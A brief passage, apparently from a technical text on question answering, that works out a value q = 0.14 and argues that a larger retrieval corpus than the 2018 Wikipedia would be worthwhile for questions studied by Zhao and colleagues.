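This gives q = 0.14. The share was 37% in the training questions that Zhao and colleagues checked against the 2018 Wikipedia, so a larger corpus would be worthwhile for those questions even if the gain were only 14 points.
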